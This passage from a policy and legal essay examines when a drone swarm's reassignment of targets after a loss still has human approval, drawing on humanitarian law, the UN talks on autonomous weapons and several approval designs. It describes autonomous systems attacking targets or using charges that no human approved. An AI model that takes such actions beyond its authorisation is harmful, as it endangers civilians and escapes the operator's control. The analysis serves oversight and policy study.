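3. refrain from an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

The article also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least.

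The duty about weapons and methods makes it legally relevant which drone is sent to which target. If A carries a small charge and C a large one, somebody has to consider whether the large one is acceptable at target 2, and approving the task list does not include that judgment. The rule about similar targets also matters, because the swarm has to give up one target after a loss. If targets 2 and 3 had been worth 6 and 5.9 points to C, the planner would still have sent it to target 2, even if that target were in a crowded market, unless the objective function counted the people there.

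Article 57 does not expressly require the same person to approve each change, or anyone to approve individual pairings of drones and targets. A commander who orders an artillery battery to destroy a bridge does not usually choose the gun, and if one gun breaks down, the crew of another can fire. But that crew can hold fire if they notice a bus on the bridge. When a swarm has lost its link to its operator, there may be nobody who can stop the attack for such a reason.

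When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack falls only on those with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. Read narrowly, this would leave nobody with the duty once jamming cuts the link, which would benefit those who use weapons they cannot recall. A more sensible reading puts more weight on the earlier duties, so that a commander who knows she may be unable to stop the attack has to choose tighter limits before it starts.

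### The UN talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Since 2024, a Group of Governmental Experts under the treaty has worked on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft as of 18 December, has two provisions that bear on reassignment. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a system can carry out autonomously. They should also make sure that the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention.

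The draft did not define "mission parameters", so it is unclear whether C's move changed them. The move left the task list and operating area the same but changed one of the two remaining pairings, so it changed the parameters only if they include the pairings.

The United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts revised its draft several times in 2026. According to a machine-made transcript of the 3 September session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Chair said the new draft uses "material" throughout because words like "substantially" are ambiguous. "Material" seems no clearer when applied to a drone that changes target.

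The next day the Chair recorded a more helpful understanding. According to the United Nations transcript, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they have identified. It differs from a category within which the system picks its own targets. The American distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank is very similar. An operator who marks targets 1, 2 and 3 has determined a group, and the swarm redistributes its drones among those targets.

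The two definitions also differ because the American one depends on how the weapon is intended to function, whereas the Chair stressed that the UN characterisation depends on what the system can do. A swarm that can also search for and attack targets by category might therefore count as an autonomous weapon under the UN characterisation even when its operator has marked every target by hand.

Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that it understood the paragraph on mission parameters to permit autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorised. It rejected any requirement for constant direct control. On this broad reading, C would hardly ever have to request approval if the authorised parameters were wide enough.

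The experts adopted their report by consensus that evening. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", describes the outcome fairly. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Russia wanted each state to decide for itself what form human control should take. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

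Those negotiations did not begin. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at the November review conference at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the conference ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be binding. For now, existing law and national policy have to determine whether approval of a target still holds when a swarm reassigns it.

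### The Red Cross and Britain

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter rules than those in the experts' draft. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would also limit the use of autonomous weapons against objects to those that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, which can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying only civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

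This restriction would make reassignment safer in one respect, because if target 2 is a tank, it will still be a tank when C arrives, however late. But the restriction does not address the target's surroundings, and the tank may have stopped beside a school in the meantime. For that risk, the ICRC relies on other parts of the draft, including the rule against using a system whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.

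Britain's position could allow approval in advance. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts that this involvement may be real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Britain welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate under the same convention, but did not propose any rule on when a system needs human approval again.

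In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties under Britain's current targeting plans, and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without such records, nobody could find out whether reassigned strikes harm more civilians than strikes that follow the original plan.

### The argument that approval carries over

The case for letting C attack is that the operator wanted target 2 destroyed, target 2 is still there, and only the drone carrying the charge has changed. There is a precedent for approving a group of targets without deciding which weapon hits which target. The US think tank CNAS (2021) describes guided munitions that release smaller ones over a concentrated group of targets chosen by human operators. Each small munition then selects and attacks one of these targets without human intervention.

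The argument is sound when the drones are interchangeable. If A and C carry the same charge, arrive within seconds of each other and attack tanks in an empty field, a new approval would add almost nothing. The small munitions in the CNAS example are close to this case because they come from one carrier and come down over one place. A swarm with mixed charges, spread over several kilometres, can differ from it in at least five ways.

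**A different warhead.** In the farmhouse example, the operator swapped the charges so that the light one would go to the fuel truck beside the house. Suppose a third drone waits in reserve with another heavy charge, and the enemy shoots down the drone with the light one. The planner now sends the reserve drone to the fuel truck, and the expected value of that attack rises from 2 points to 3.6. The target is the same, but the operator had made the swap to prevent an attack on it with a heavy charge. Her swap only paired a particular drone with the truck, so it no longer had any effect once that drone was lost, whereas a constraint on heavy charges near houses would still have applied.

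C has to divert from target 3 to target 2, so it may arrive minutes later than A would have. A truck that was on an open road when the operator approved the attack may be in a village by then, whereas the delay hardly matters if the target is a radar on a concrete base. No single expiry time for approvals therefore suits every target.

Reassignment can change the approach path. Drone A would have flown to target 2 over fields, but its replacement, drone C, comes from the other side, over a row of houses. The enemy has just shown that it can shoot down a drone. If it hits three in ten, three in ten explosive charges will come down somewhere along the path instead of at the target. The planner's value for assigning C to target 2 may include distance and battery, but it includes the risk to people under the path only if somebody added it.

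Suppose drone C cannot reach target 2 in time and switches to another target. If the operator had put that target on a reserve list, she selected it, though perhaps with less care than the first three. If C picked it from its own detections, as the drone at Karlskoga could, her approval does not cover it.

The most obvious new target may be the gun that shot down drone A. Directive 3000.09 waives the senior review for weapons that select equipment as targets to defend unmanned vehicles, as long as an operator supervises them. The weapon's design must let the operator intervene and stop an engagement. A swarm with such a design might still qualify when jamming cuts it off, but the operator could no longer stop an engagement.

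The other drones may have lost contact with A without knowing whether the enemy has shot it down. In the earlier example of weapon-target assignment, the best plan sends A to target 2 and the other two drones to target 1. If the planner treats A as lost, it moves C to target 2, where C would remove four points of surviving value if A were gone. But if A is still flying with a broken radio, both attack target 2, and C removes only 0.8 points there. The total surviving value is then slightly higher, at 2.8 compared with 2.6 if C had stayed on target 1.

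The legal assessment also changes, because C's charge endangers the same bystanders for a fifth of the expected advantage. If A struck first, the people at risk may include people who came to help and wounded or surrendering crew members, whom the law protects.

The premise that only the carrier differs fails most often. The premise that the target is the same fails when the target has moved or the swarm has found a new one. The operator's intention carries over to the new assignment only if it was to destroy the target by any means, and an operator who has just swapped two charges clearly meant something narrower.

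### The argument for asking again

On the opposite view, an approval is a judgement about one particular attack, with a known weapon, time and place. If any of these changes, nobody has judged the new attack, even if it is sensible. The *Rolling text* states that international humanitarian law imposes its obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". If the planner chooses the charge for target 2 after the last human decision, a person still has the duty to choose the weapon with care but has not made the choice.

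Repeated losses make this argument stronger. After A's loss, B attacks target 1 and C attacks target 2. If the enemy then shoots down B, C is worth 8 points on target 1 and 6 on target 2, so the planner moves C again, to target 1. Each step replaced one lost drone, but after two steps the only attack left is a pairing the operator never approved. A rule that permits every change below some threshold can therefore let the swarm drift far from the plan she approved, unless the software measures each change against that plan rather than the latest one.

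Taken strictly, however, this view would require her consent even when an identical drone takes over a second later. An operator who received many such requests would probably approve them without reading them, and her approval would then no longer protect anyone.

### When nobody can ask

Asking the operator to approve the new target may be impossible in practice. If she can transmit only once a minute, as with Swarmer's software in Ukraine, her answer may take almost a minute to reach the swarm. Under heavy jamming it never arrives. Jamming is likely to coincide with the losses that make a new decision necessary, because the enemy shooting at the drones is also the one jamming them.

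But the choice is wider than attacking without permission or giving up:

| Rule when the link is down | What happens after A's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Break off all attacks | B and C turn back | 0 |
| Keep the approved pairings | B attacks target 1, C attacks target 3 | 11 |
| Reassign within approved limits | C attacks target 2 if it meets the limits, and otherwise target 3 | 15 or 11 |
| Reassign freely | C attacks whatever scores highest | 15 or more |

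Keeping the approved pairings loses only four points here, because C still has a target that the operator approved for it. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison between an old approved plan and a new unapproved one, that the approved pairings have a 5% chance of being flawed and the new plan has a 20% chance. C should then stay with target 3 if a flawed attack would do more than about 27 points of harm. By comparison, target 1, the most valuable of the three, is worth at most 10 points. If the nearest civilians are many kilometres away, the harm is likely to be well below 27 points, and C should switch.

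Directive 3000.09 does not require the most cautious rule. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and explains that minimising the consequences of failure does not mean "never engaging targets". The *Rolling text* asks for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that have a mechanism for destroying or disabling themselves. A drone that cannot receive an abort order could meet the second condition with a timer that destroys or disables it.

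### Approval with limits

The designs between these extremes let the operator approve an attack together with the conditions under which it may go ahead. The planner then treats any pairing outside the conditions as infeasible, just as it would if the drone lacked the battery. Part of the judgement about whether an attack is appropriate thereby becomes a constraint that software can check without a radio link. For target 2, the conditions might look like this:

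| Limit | Example for target 2 | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Attack before 14:20 | A family car arrives at 14:15 |
| Place | Target within 200 metres of where the operator saw it, approach from the north | The map lacks a new house |
| Weapon | One charge of at most 1 kilogram | A drone that has fallen silent attacks as well |
| Harm | No people visible within 50 metres | People are indoors |

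To guard against the double attack, the software can count a silent drone as alive until it would have reached its target. C would then wait, or attack target 3 first. The limit on harm is the hardest to apply because it depends on what a small camera can recognise in the last few seconds. The other limits partly make up for this, because the camera has less to get wrong when a small charge arrives soon and strikes in open country.

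The *Rolling text* names similar limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. It does not list the size of the charge, although that limit matters most in the farmhouse example.

**Approving the replacements in advance.** The planner can work out before take-off what it would do after each possible loss:

| Drone lost | Best remaining plan | New pairing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
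| A | B attacks target 1, C attacks target 2 | C on target 2 | 15 |
| B | A attacks target 2, C attacks target 1 | C on target 1 | 17 |
| C | A attacks target 2, B attacks target 1 | None | 18 |

The operator has to check only two pairings beyond the three in the original plan, which takes six seconds at three seconds each. She can also approve all of this as one sentence, "C replaces whichever drone is lost." That would suit the participant in the Southampton experiment who wanted to tell the planner in advance what to do if a particular drone dropped out.

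This is impractical for larger swarms, because losses among ten drones can leave any of 1,023 groups of survivors, each with its own best plan. But ten drones and ten targets make only 100 pairings, which an operator could review in five minutes before the mission. She would mark each pairing as acceptable or not, and after a loss the planner could use any plan made up of acceptable ones. Suppose she refuses C on target 2 because its charge is too large. If A is lost, the best permitted plan sends B to target 2 and C to target 1, for 13 points. That is two points fewer than the best plan without her refusal, but a drone she accepted for target 2 still attacks it.

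Reviewing pairings one at a time works only if each is acceptable regardless of the others. Two drones may each be acceptable against target 2 but do too much damage together. A pairing may also be safe only while another drone jams a radar. Such conditions have to be entered as separate constraints.

**Ranked reserve targets.** The operator can also list reserve targets in order of priority, each with its own limits. If target 2 has driven into a village, drone C takes the first reserve target it can reach within that target's limits, or returns or lands if there is none. Because the operator selected each reserve target individually, the swarm still meets the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and probably fits the UN Chair's understanding of a specific group. A standing instruction to attack similar vehicles would not satisfy either one.

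**Asking only when a limit is crossed.** The swarm sends the operator a request only if its best plan would exceed the approved limits and the link works. A useful request would state which limit the plan crosses, what it would gain, how long she has to answer and what the drone will do if she does not. For C, it could read "Target 2 with a 2-kilogram charge; limit 1 kilogram; gain four points; 40 seconds to answer; otherwise target 3." If she does not answer, the drone carries out an attack she has already approved, whereas under a veto period it would carry out the one she has not seen.

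Requests will tend to arrive in bursts, since an enemy that can shoot down one drone may shoot down several. An operator who expects this has a reason to set wide limits to avoid interruptions, much as many participants in the OPS-USERS experiments ignored the planner's prompts. The commander may therefore need to cap how wide she can set them. An approval valid for six hours, anywhere in 100 square kilometres and with any charge on board limits the time, place and weapon, but it leaves almost every decision about target 2 to the planner.
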